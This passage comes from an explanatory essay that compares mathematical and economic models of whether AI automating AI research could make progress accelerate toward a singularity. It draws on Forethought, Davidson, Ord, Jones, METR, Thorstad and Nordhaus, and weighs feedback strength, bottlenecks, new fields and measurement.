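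Both growth rates are uncertain. Some measured progress in algorithms came from methods that help only in larger training runs. That progress would not continue on a fixed stock of chips, so the ratio may be too high. On the other hand, measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more than doing old tasks more efficiently. The choice of comparison also matters, because among computer algorithms in general, close to half the families hardly improved over several decades.

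The second step adjusts for computing power. AI researchers can multiply, but if the number of chips is fixed, the computing power for their experiments can't. Forethought uses the equation

dS/dt ∝ (L^α·C^(1−α))^λ·S^(1−β),

where S is the level of software, L is the labour of thinking about it and C is computing power for experiments. The exponent α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments, λ is the penalty for working in parallel, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the thinking, L is proportional to S. With C fixed, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λα − β). This is the many-field model's equation with φ = λα and b/s = β, so r is λα/β. A ratio of 2 between software growth and effort growth would shrink to an r of 1 if thinking and experiments had equal weight.

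After this adjustment, and another for AI systems becoming smarter as well as cheaper, Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That estimate adds little information because it follows directly from the range. Forethought spread its probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and 58 percent of the logarithmic distance from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. If both ends of the range were a fifth lower, the chance would be 48 percent.

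### A large first jump and a small acceleration

Full automation would also speed up research immediately, before any feedback. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is 900 times as much thinking, but Forethought expects it to make software progress only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. When it asked five AI researchers about the effect on AI progress overall, their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, added up to more than their estimates of the total.

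If a 900-fold increase in labour makes research eight times faster, φ is about 0.3. With r = 1.2, b/s is then about 0.25, so the feedback is only slightly stronger than the drag. Each doubling of software takes 2^(φ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table gives the result for φ = 0.3. Software also has an upper limit in this model, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it, so any acceleration must end before that point.

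| r at the start | Length of the second doubling relative to the first | Share of the doublings to the limit completed when acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | Never accelerates |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 72% |

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement, feedback shortens the doubling time to about 10 days before progress starts to slow. Software doubles about 22 times in the first year. At the recent pace, that would take five and a half years, or a little under three if computing power also kept growing at its recent rate.

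This is close to Forethought's main result, a roughly 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year. Forethought puts the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20 percent. In the run above, the gain comes entirely from the first jump. If the doubling time had stayed at 11 days, the year would have brought about four years of progress. So for the first year, whether r is above 1 matters less than the size of the first jump. It matters much more if r is well above 1 and the limit is far away, and those cases account for the 20 percent chance of ten years.

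Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its exact numbers. The largest unknown is the limit on improvement, which Forethought places between a million-fold and a ten-million-billion-fold. Forethought also assumes that nobody slows the process down to check that it is safe, which makes the forecast too fast, and that the company gets no new chips, which makes it too slow.

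### Several kinds of research that help one another

AI could also do research on chips, energy and manufacturing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models several research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research easier in others. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

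A simplified case with two sectors shows how feedback loops add up. Suppose the amount of AI labour is software efficiency times the number of calculations chips can do, and the same AI researchers work on both software and chips. One doubling of research input brings r₁ doublings of software efficiency and r₂ doublings of chip performance, so AI labour doubles r₁ + r₂ times. Progress accelerates if this sum is above 1. Two sectors with r = 0.7 would each slow down alone, but together their sum is 1.4. If more output also pays for more chips, that adds a third term.

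In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Such a small percentage can be enough because, if software alone has an r of 0.9, the other loops need to add only slightly more than 0.1 to bring the total above the threshold of 1. The model is therefore most sensitive to small changes when software is close to the threshold, which is where Forethought's median puts it.

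Davidson and colleagues also modeled cases with bottlenecks, in which tasks that still need people hold back the rest. A singularity still occurred if AI took over further tasks fast enough. New required fields make that harder because they keep adding to the work that remains.

### Each round of improvement takes time

A singularity within six years also depends on treating feedback as continuous. In practice, a better training method helps AI researchers only after somebody has trained a new system with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time one round of this feedback takes the *generation time*. He proves that a singularity requires capability to grow without limit as the rounds continue, and the generation time to shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

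A singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite, however much progress each one makes. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth round takes 1/2ⁿ of a year, all the rounds fit into one year, and adding the same fixed amount of capability each round is enough to produce a singularity.

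In the many-field model with φ = 1 and the usual values, performance reaches infinity in year 20. Suppose instead that improvements reach the researchers only once a year, when a new AI system comes out. Performance is then about 91 in year 20, about 580 in year 22 and about four million in year 25. The singularity disappears, but performance still grows so fast that the difference may matter little in practice.

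Generation times vary widely. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools, takes seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower loops also produce improvements.

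If the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth speeds up only while the rounds are getting shorter. It then settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off. The middle phase would look like the start of a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds can get.

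He also points out that models like Davidson's describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because A measures how efficiently AI does its work. The models may therefore give a lower bound on progress, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But unlimited cheap labour would not necessarily be good at everything, particularly tasks whose results are hard to check.

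### New fields that start without automation

None of these estimates includes new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A new field may well begin that way, because nobody has collected data on it or worked out how to tell good results from bad ones. As an illustration, suppose the number of fields grows at a rate ν, and AI takes over the fields that still need people at a rate a. If w is the share of fields that still need people,

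dw/dt = ν − (a + ν)w.

New fields raise w, the share of fields not yet automated, while automation and growth in the total number of fields lower it. The share settles at ν/(a + ν), so the automated share settles at a/(a + ν). If automation proceeds at a = 50 percent a year and the number of fields grows at ν = 5 percent a year, AI ends up doing the research in 91 percent of fields, but never in all of them.

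Amdahl's law then caps the speed-up. If one eleventh of the work goes no faster than before, the whole can go at most 11 times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. In general the cap is 1 + a/ν. If ν is 25 percent, AI does 67 percent of the fields and the cap is 3. If AI is only ten times as fast as people in its fields, the speed-ups fall from 11 and 3 to 5.5 and 2.5.

The analysis so far assumes that new fields appear at a fixed rate. In the many-field model, advances create new fields, so research that goes three times faster should create them three times faster too. The last column of the table includes this effect.

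| New fields a year | Automated share at fixed rates | Cap at fixed rates | Cap if faster research creates fields faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 51 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 91% | 11 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 67% | 3 | 2 |

The higher caps fall most, because they allow the largest increase in the rate at which fields appear. But faster research could also speed up automation. If both rates rise in proportion to research speed, the caps return to their original levels. They disappear only if automation keeps speeding up relative to the creation of fields, for instance because AI systems learn to handle a new speciality on the day it appears.

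The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described a similar race in 2018, for the economy as a whole. In their model, automation takes tasks away from workers, while new tasks arise in which people have an advantage. The race tends to correct itself because, if automation gets ahead, wages fall relative to the cost of machines, and firms have less reason to automate and more reason to create work for people. AI companies have much less reason to respond this way, because researchers' wages are small compared with the cost of letting expensive chips sit idle behind a bottleneck. The model therefore supports the idea that automation and new tasks can stay in balance, but gives little reason to expect a balance in AI research.

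### Can money speed up what is left?

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work goes no faster than before, but a laboratory that no longer pays people for automated tasks can spend the money on the remaining ones. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models this reallocation. It holds the research budget fixed and combines tasks using an average that low values pull down sharply, often the harmonic mean.

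If only one task in eleven still needs people, each of those tasks gets 11 times as much money and goes 11 times as fast. The automated tasks also stop taking up any time, so the maximum speedup is 11 × 11, or 121. With a third of tasks left, it is 9. If more people or money can't speed up the remaining work, the maximum with one task in eleven left is 11 instead of 121. They probably can if the work is labelling data, but not if it is waiting for a long experiment.

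Jones starts from the fact that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, materials and buildings. The next table gives his results for the harmonic mean when machines become infinitely productive at the tasks listed.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of today's non-labour tasks | 1.44 |
| All of today's non-labour tasks | 2.25 |
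| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI does about half of human researchers' tasks. Beyond that point, automating more tasks means AI can be much less productive and still achieve the same speed-up. To make research ten times faster, AI has to become 100 times as productive if it does 60 percent of the tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it does 80 percent.

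Some evidence for the harmonic mean comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how strongly contributions complement each other in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. But that study compared different people, and people and machines may combine differently. Jones also points to his own work, where his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed thousands of times faster.

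There is a good reply to this for AI, and Jones makes part of it himself. In subjects that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, very capable AI could make progress many times faster. AI research is closer to these than drug development is, since it needs no patients, but its experiments require scarce computing power.

The disagreement with Forethought is largely about how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two have equal weight and the computing power for experiments is fixed. If they combine through a geometric mean, as in Forethought's equation before its penalty for parallel work, 900 times as much thinking makes research 30 times faster. If they combine through a harmonic mean, no amount of thinking makes research more than twice as fast. Forethought answers that researchers have repeatedly found ways to run experiments more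 efficiently, so the same chips could run more of them over time. These efficiency gains would raise the limit, but they would have to continue for as long as the explosion did.

Jones's model, like the other models of automation here, has a fixed set of tasks. If AI took over 90 percent of today's tasks and research then created new ones that need people, the cap would fall below 225. If there were as many of these new tasks as AI had left to people, and the total weight of the other tasks stayed the same, the cap would be a quarter as high.

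### Improvements that AI can reach

Jones's model divides research into tasks, but discoveries can also be easy or hard, and AI agents may find only the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help people pick apples and are quick and cheap but can't reach the top of the tree.

Suppose AI agents quickly find 40 percent of the remaining improvements to a training program, and running the same agents again finds no more. If people find a tenth of the remaining improvements each year, they would have needed almost five years to get that far. Afterward, people still find a tenth of the remainder each year, so the agents have moved progress forward without making it permanently faster.

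Each new generation of agents brings another jump because it can solve harder problems. If companies release new systems often, the jumps may blend into a smooth curve. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with models in which AI gives research a lasting increase in speed, either by making human researchers faster or by replacing them fully.

The examples they collected up to March 2026 broadly fit. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one important part of the training code for the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. These were real gains that he had missed, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

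The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison between people and AI systems. Over 77 records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, and AI systems were credited in four recent improvements. One of these replaced slow code with a library function and another combined two operations, each saving about 1 percent. Muon, a new training method that people invented in 2024, saved 21 percent. However, people found Muon early, when there was more left to find. After the first fifteenfold gain, many further records together only about doubled the speed. A fair test would give people and AI systems the same starting point.

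Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could improve a well-studied program by as much as a professional does in a week, though elsewhere in the same note they say a month. This is a one-time gain for each program. The estimates date from early 2026, and their model implies that stronger agents will find improvements that the agents of that time could not.

The model doesn't rule out an explosion. When the robots do AI research, they in effect grow taller by eating the apples they pick. Growth sustains itself if each gain in height brings enough new apples within reach to produce an equal or larger gain in the next generation. If ability is measured by the length of task an agent can complete, each doubling in one generation must lead to more than one doubling in the next. This is the condition r > 1 again, except that r now depends on how many discoveries lie just above the agents' reach,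 and may change from one generation to the next.

New fields could supply more discoveries that agents can make. Cunningham and Shetty mention that each human discovery makes room for agents to find others, but leave this out of their model. Agents could make quick progress in a new field because nobody has solved its easy problems yet. But the field could still slow research overall if it also needs a few difficult discoveries that only people can make. How much new fields slow AI research therefore depends on both the number of fields and how many of these difficult discoveries they require.

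### More layers, smaller gains

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training open language models, expects the growing complexity of AI systems to slow their progress. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay criticising the AI 2027 forecast, he borrowed the term *complexity brake* from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each step towards understanding intelligence would make further steps harder. Lambert gave the example of ChatGPT. GPT-4 had answered every question with a single model, but the later product also needed search, memory and the ability to run code. He argued that the more layers a system has, the less any one change improves it.

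This is the same effect as in the many-field model, where an advance that adds s to one field adds only s/N to the whole. But the argument leaves out that smaller gains prevent acceleration only if the number of advances a year doesn't rise fast enough to make up for them. In the model, with φ = 1 and the usual values, N is 20 times its starting value by year 19, so each advance improves the whole by a twentieth as much as at first. But there are 400 times as many advances a year, so performance grows 20 times as fast.

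In his 2026 post *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert gave reasons to doubt that the number of useful advances would keep up. He agreed that AI models would become central to developing their successors, but expected more repetition and loss as companies added agents and computing power, making progress look more linear than exponential. In the model, this means that φ falls as research grows, which is a stronger argument than smaller gains alone. But the losses may also shrink, since AI companies have good reason to improve coordination between agents. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it.

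Epoch AI's later curve-fitting counts against the 2025 essay's claim that AI abilities were continuing on trend and not accelerating. Lambert's account of how much of the work is messy is more convincing. In one project, a small set of artificial training examples for following instructions unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics too. He called this a lucky find, and it's hard to see how an agent that only optimizes a score would have known to look for it.

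He also proposed a test. If more research reliably led to extremely fast progress, AI companies should use most of their computing power for research and much less for serving customers. But a company could also serve customers because their payments buy the chips for later research, as in the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model.

### What current measurements can distinguish

Several of these models predict that AI progress gets faster at some point, so a speed-up alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A single change to a steeper line described Epoch AI's data best. That change could reflect a large first jump from automation, a shorter generation time, or an advance in training methods unrelated to AI doing research. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, mostly through AI help with code, ties the speed-up more directly to automation. But Amdahl's law also allows a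 doubled pace if AI does half of the work and people do the other half at their old speed.

The evidence looks more conflicting than it is because people use the same words differently. Two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* wrote in a note for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, and that this has caused much confusion. Ord uses the term even when people still do nearly all the work. In that sense it has already begun, since AI systems help write their successors' code, but that doesn't mean r is above 1. Naam's conclusion that the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself is compatible with Forethought's median of 1.2, because Naam describes the current loop and Forethought describes the loop after AI has replaced every researcher.

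Rising growth rates would not settle the matter either. A measure that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would be growing faster than exponentially, but Ord notes that it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever. Conversely, Forethought's median case has a true acceleration, but it shortens the doubling time by about a day in eleven, which no existing benchmark could detect.

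AI companies could themselves record the quantities that distinguish the models. They know how long each round of training takes and whether it is getting shorter. They could run the same research agents twice on one program to see how much the second run still finds. They could also list the work that still needs people each year and note how much of it belongs to specialities that did not exist the year before, which would give rough values for both a and ν.

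## How well can such simple models predict technological change?

Even if the many-field model were exactly right, a forecaster would need years of data to tell where progress was heading. The table uses the usual values: s = 0.1, b = 0.05, and initially ten fields and ten advances a year.

| Feedback strength φ | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
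| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 100 |

After five years, the highest value is only 14 percent above the lowest. After 18 years, it is 28 times as high.

All four rows start at 10 percent growth a year, but a real forecaster has a harder task because nobody knows the starting growth rate either. If φ is 0 and growth starts at 13.3 percent, A also reaches 1.78 after five years, staying within about 4 percent of the φ = 1 curve until then. By year 18, A is only 4.8, compared with 100 on the φ = 1 curve.

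Comparing doubling times helps because an error in the starting rate changes them all by the same factor. With φ = 1, the second doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the first, and with φ = 0 it takes 1.41 times as long. But the comparison requires two doublings, which take ten years even with φ = 1, and that is half the time to the singularity.

### What the equations leave out

These calculations assume that b and s never change. Suppose φ is 1, but b doubles to 0.1 in year ten. Growth has risen to 20 percent a year by then, and the change stops it from rising further, so A is about 20 in year 18 instead of 100. No statistical method could find this change in the first ten years of data, because nothing in those years depends on it.

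It is also unclear what counts as one field. Networking could be one field or three (cables, switches and communication software). A finer division doesn't change the ratio b/s if it applies to every field. For example, splitting every field into two equal halves doubles N and b, but it also doubles s, because each advance now falls on a field half the size.

Counting specialities overstates b if the division into fields gets finer over time. Suppose ten fields each split in two over 200 advances, and the split adds no work. An analyst who counts specialities will find ten new fields, calculate b = 0.05 and conclude that acceleration requires φ above 0.5. But b is actually 0, so any positive feedback is enough for acceleration.

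Measures of performance involve similar choices. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that expanding the set of test tasks shortened the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones, although the models were the same. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one.

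The core model has no budget limit either. With φ = 1, researchers make 1,000 advances a year by year 18 and 100,000 a year ten weeks before the singularity. If every advance needs at least $1 million of electricity and materials, research costs at least $10 million a year at the start, $1 billion a year in year 18 and $100 billion a year ten weeks before the singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a general financial limit. If a developer can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of its capital, and borrowing is never free, its capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. The proof assumes that profits rise less than proportionally with capital, which might not hold for a company whose technology was improving explosively.

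Investment also shows what companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The paper estimates from this spending that the firms are betting on a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, though they could be wrong.

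### Two forecasts of automated AI research

The form of an equation can determine the result before any data are used, as it did when Chollet's formula capped total knowledge. More careful forecasts can have the same problem.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new forecasting model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with AI research. The group's old model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives 2032. For full automation of coding, the group says its median moved by about three to five years. Most of the shift came from a better treatment of how AI speeds up research rather than from new evidence.

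The revision is a point in favour of writing models down, since the group could find the weak part and replace it. But it also shows that the old model's range of outcomes left out one of the largest uncertainties, whether its equations were right. Eli Lifland had allowed for this informally by putting his own median at 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. With his settings, the new model gives late 2030, and he has again added time for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. His median is now mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of one after 2085.

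The group says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". One of these guesses sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) reports that changing this parameter alone can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

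The note's author, Thomas Kwa, reduced the model's 33 parameters to eight. His equations are

dS/dt = R·S^(1−β)  and  R = (L/(1 − f))^α·C^ζ.

S is the efficiency of AI software, R the rate of research, L the number of human researchers and C the available computing power. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, while α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. AI does a share f of the research tasks, and people work only on the rest. When f is 50 percent, each remaining task gets twice as many people as it would without automation, and when f is 99 percent, each gets 100 times as many. The share f rises along an S-curve as C and S grow, but never reaches 100 percent.

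In the median run, f passes 99 percent in 2032. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output, even though Kwa chose several conservative assumptions. Growth in computing power contributes more to this increase than automation does. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a large exception, because much of the disagreement is about whether progress will hit a wall.

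Both models point to about 2032 despite their very different complexity, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The dates refer to different milestones, and Kwa took his parameter ranges mainly from educated guesses in other forecasting models. He also couldn't test his model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Both models use a fixed list of tasks, so they leave out new fields. If new fields start without automation, as in the earlier calculation, AI can reach a 99 percent share only if automation proceeds 99 times as fast as new fields appear.

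### Has the curve already bent?

METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve that first bends upwards and then levels off, to the same results for 15 leading models. They found that the inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, was 6 June 2025. This type of curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fit implied that time horizons would never reach double their June 2025 level.

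The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise exactly this error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. Without logarithms, a ten-minute error counts the same for a system that can do three-hour tasks as for one that can only do ten-second tasks, so the few most recent models largely determine the curve. Epoch AI chose between curves in a better way, by scoring each one on data left out of the fit.

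*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, points out that the next model released was far from the fitted curve. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that their forecasts for 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later.

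The 12-hour figure is uncertain. It falls to just over seven hours without the publicly available tasks, and METR's margins of error often run from half the estimate to double. It also depends on an S-curve fitted to success rates at different task lengths. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, because the improved results fit a steeper curve, which falls to 50 percent success at a shorter task length. Even the seven-hour estimate is well above the January record.

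Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which this evidence doesn't refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Growth looks exponential as long as a new component takes off when an old one flattens. The first curve bent in November 2024, and the second was due to bend in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and level off afterwards, so only results from later AI models can distinguish the two forecasts. By then METR's tasks may be too short to test those models. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed them.

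The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still says the inflection point has passed and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts. That call is well founded, but the single-sigmoid model is now hard to defend.

The essay on Alexander's blog suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, this rule gives a 22 percent chance of a change within two years. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, the chance is about 55 percent.

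### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect its growth to keep accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim he disputes is much stronger than continued exponential growth.

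He gives five grounds for doubt. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. A single component that nobody can speed up limits the whole process. Energy, money and the laws of physics set further limits. And exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and weather prediction, though that depends on how the gains are measured.

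Thorstad's most convincing argument is that little evidence supports sustained growth. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It can't show what happens after many rounds of self-improvement. The population forecast that reached infinity in 2026 went wrong in a similar way, by projecting a period of fast growth too far.

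Thorstad's claim about harder ideas is weaker. He writes that even slowly diminishing returns would add up to a large drag over many cycles. They would, but feedback adds up too, and in the example with φ = 1 it outweighs the drag from new fields. He cites the falling productivity of chip research, but the net drag in that case was only about 0.2, and people were doing the research.

Bottlenecks and physical limits also leave a lot of room for progress. Kwa's model includes bottlenecks, diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power, and still has AI doing nearly all AI research within a decade. Software in the model improves more slowly than exponentially, so the model supports fast progress but not a singularity. On physical limits, Nordhaus (2017) calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold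 since the ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

What counts as extraordinary depends on the model too. In the many-field model without outside growth, steady exponential progress requires φs to equal b exactly, so slowdown and acceleration are both more ordinary. Thorstad's arguments are a good reason not to be confident that a singularity will happen. But he also thinks the falsity of that claim "should be uncontroversial", and he doesn't show that feedback will stay weaker than the drag, as he would need to do to support this.

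### Signs to look for in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus asked what people would see if a singularity were approaching. In his model, labour and information capital (computers and software) produce all output, and the capital gets more productive at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and capital is above 1, capital gradually takes over production and the growth rate rises without limit. With σ = 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth starts to rise rapidly after about 70 years.

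Output in this model eventually grows as an exponential of an exponential, so it stays finite at every date. Nordhaus sets the practical threshold at economic growth of 20 percent a year. He derived six signs from the model and checked them against American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates three of them every month.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result in 2017 | Stanford's rating in July 2026 |
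|---|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | Ambiguous | Not tracked, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises faster than output | Negative | Not tracked, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and R&D |
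| Official statistics miss productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked yet, hard to measure |

The two signs now rated strong were already positive in 2017, so their ratings don't necessarily mean that much has changed since then. Stanford's method compares each series with what would be likely if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so a series can earn a strong rating just by continuing an old trend. The lab says capital's share of income has done this. The change in information equipment is clearer, since its share of all equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Of the lab's 12 indicators, including several that Nordhaus didn't use, two are strong, four mild and six neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

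Productivity is the most important sign, and the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, has sounded more hopeful about it than the lab's July rating, which still shows no break from recent levels. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. The estimate and the rating can both be right, because one good year is well within the normal variation of productivity growth.

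Nordhaus got his estimate of a century by extending slow trends in a straight line, a method he called primitive. In his own model, capital accumulates faster and faster as the takeoff approaches, which is a reason to distrust a straight-line projection. A reader in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted two of the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but added that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

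The signs also depend on which model is right. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output, but Stanford expects the ratio to fall eventually because each machine will produce more. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches infinite output in a finite time even if capital and labour are complements at first (σ below 1), because growing stocks of data eventually let machines do the tasks that people did.

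### What toy models are good for

A simple model can expose an assumption inside a more complicated one. Once AI does most of the research in Kwa's model, the rate of research rises as S^(αv), where v measures how quickly better software leads to more automation. So αv corresponds to φ, and β corresponds to b/s. In Kwa's parameter ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the feedback is always weaker than the drag and software progress can't accelerate by itself. Kwa says his assumptions rule out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs also grow faster than exponentially. The threshold shows how far the model is from such growth, with r at about 0.1 in the middle of his ranges.

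Forethought's median for r is 1.2, more than ten times as high as Kwa's. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about labour. In Forethought's, AI replaces every researcher, so better software means proportionately more research labour. In Kwa's, some tasks always need people, and better software only lets them concentrate on fewer tasks. Both models predict very fast progress, so someone who compared only the forecasts could easily miss this disagreement.

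Researchers can also use a threshold to decide what to measure. In Kwa's model, β and v affect the date of 99 percent automation most. He suggests estimating v by measuring how much AI speeds up research in experiments repeated as models improve, or by listing what gets automated each year. The share f could be estimated from similar experiments, records of real work with coding agents, or employee surveys. Researchers can make these measurements before performance has doubled twice.
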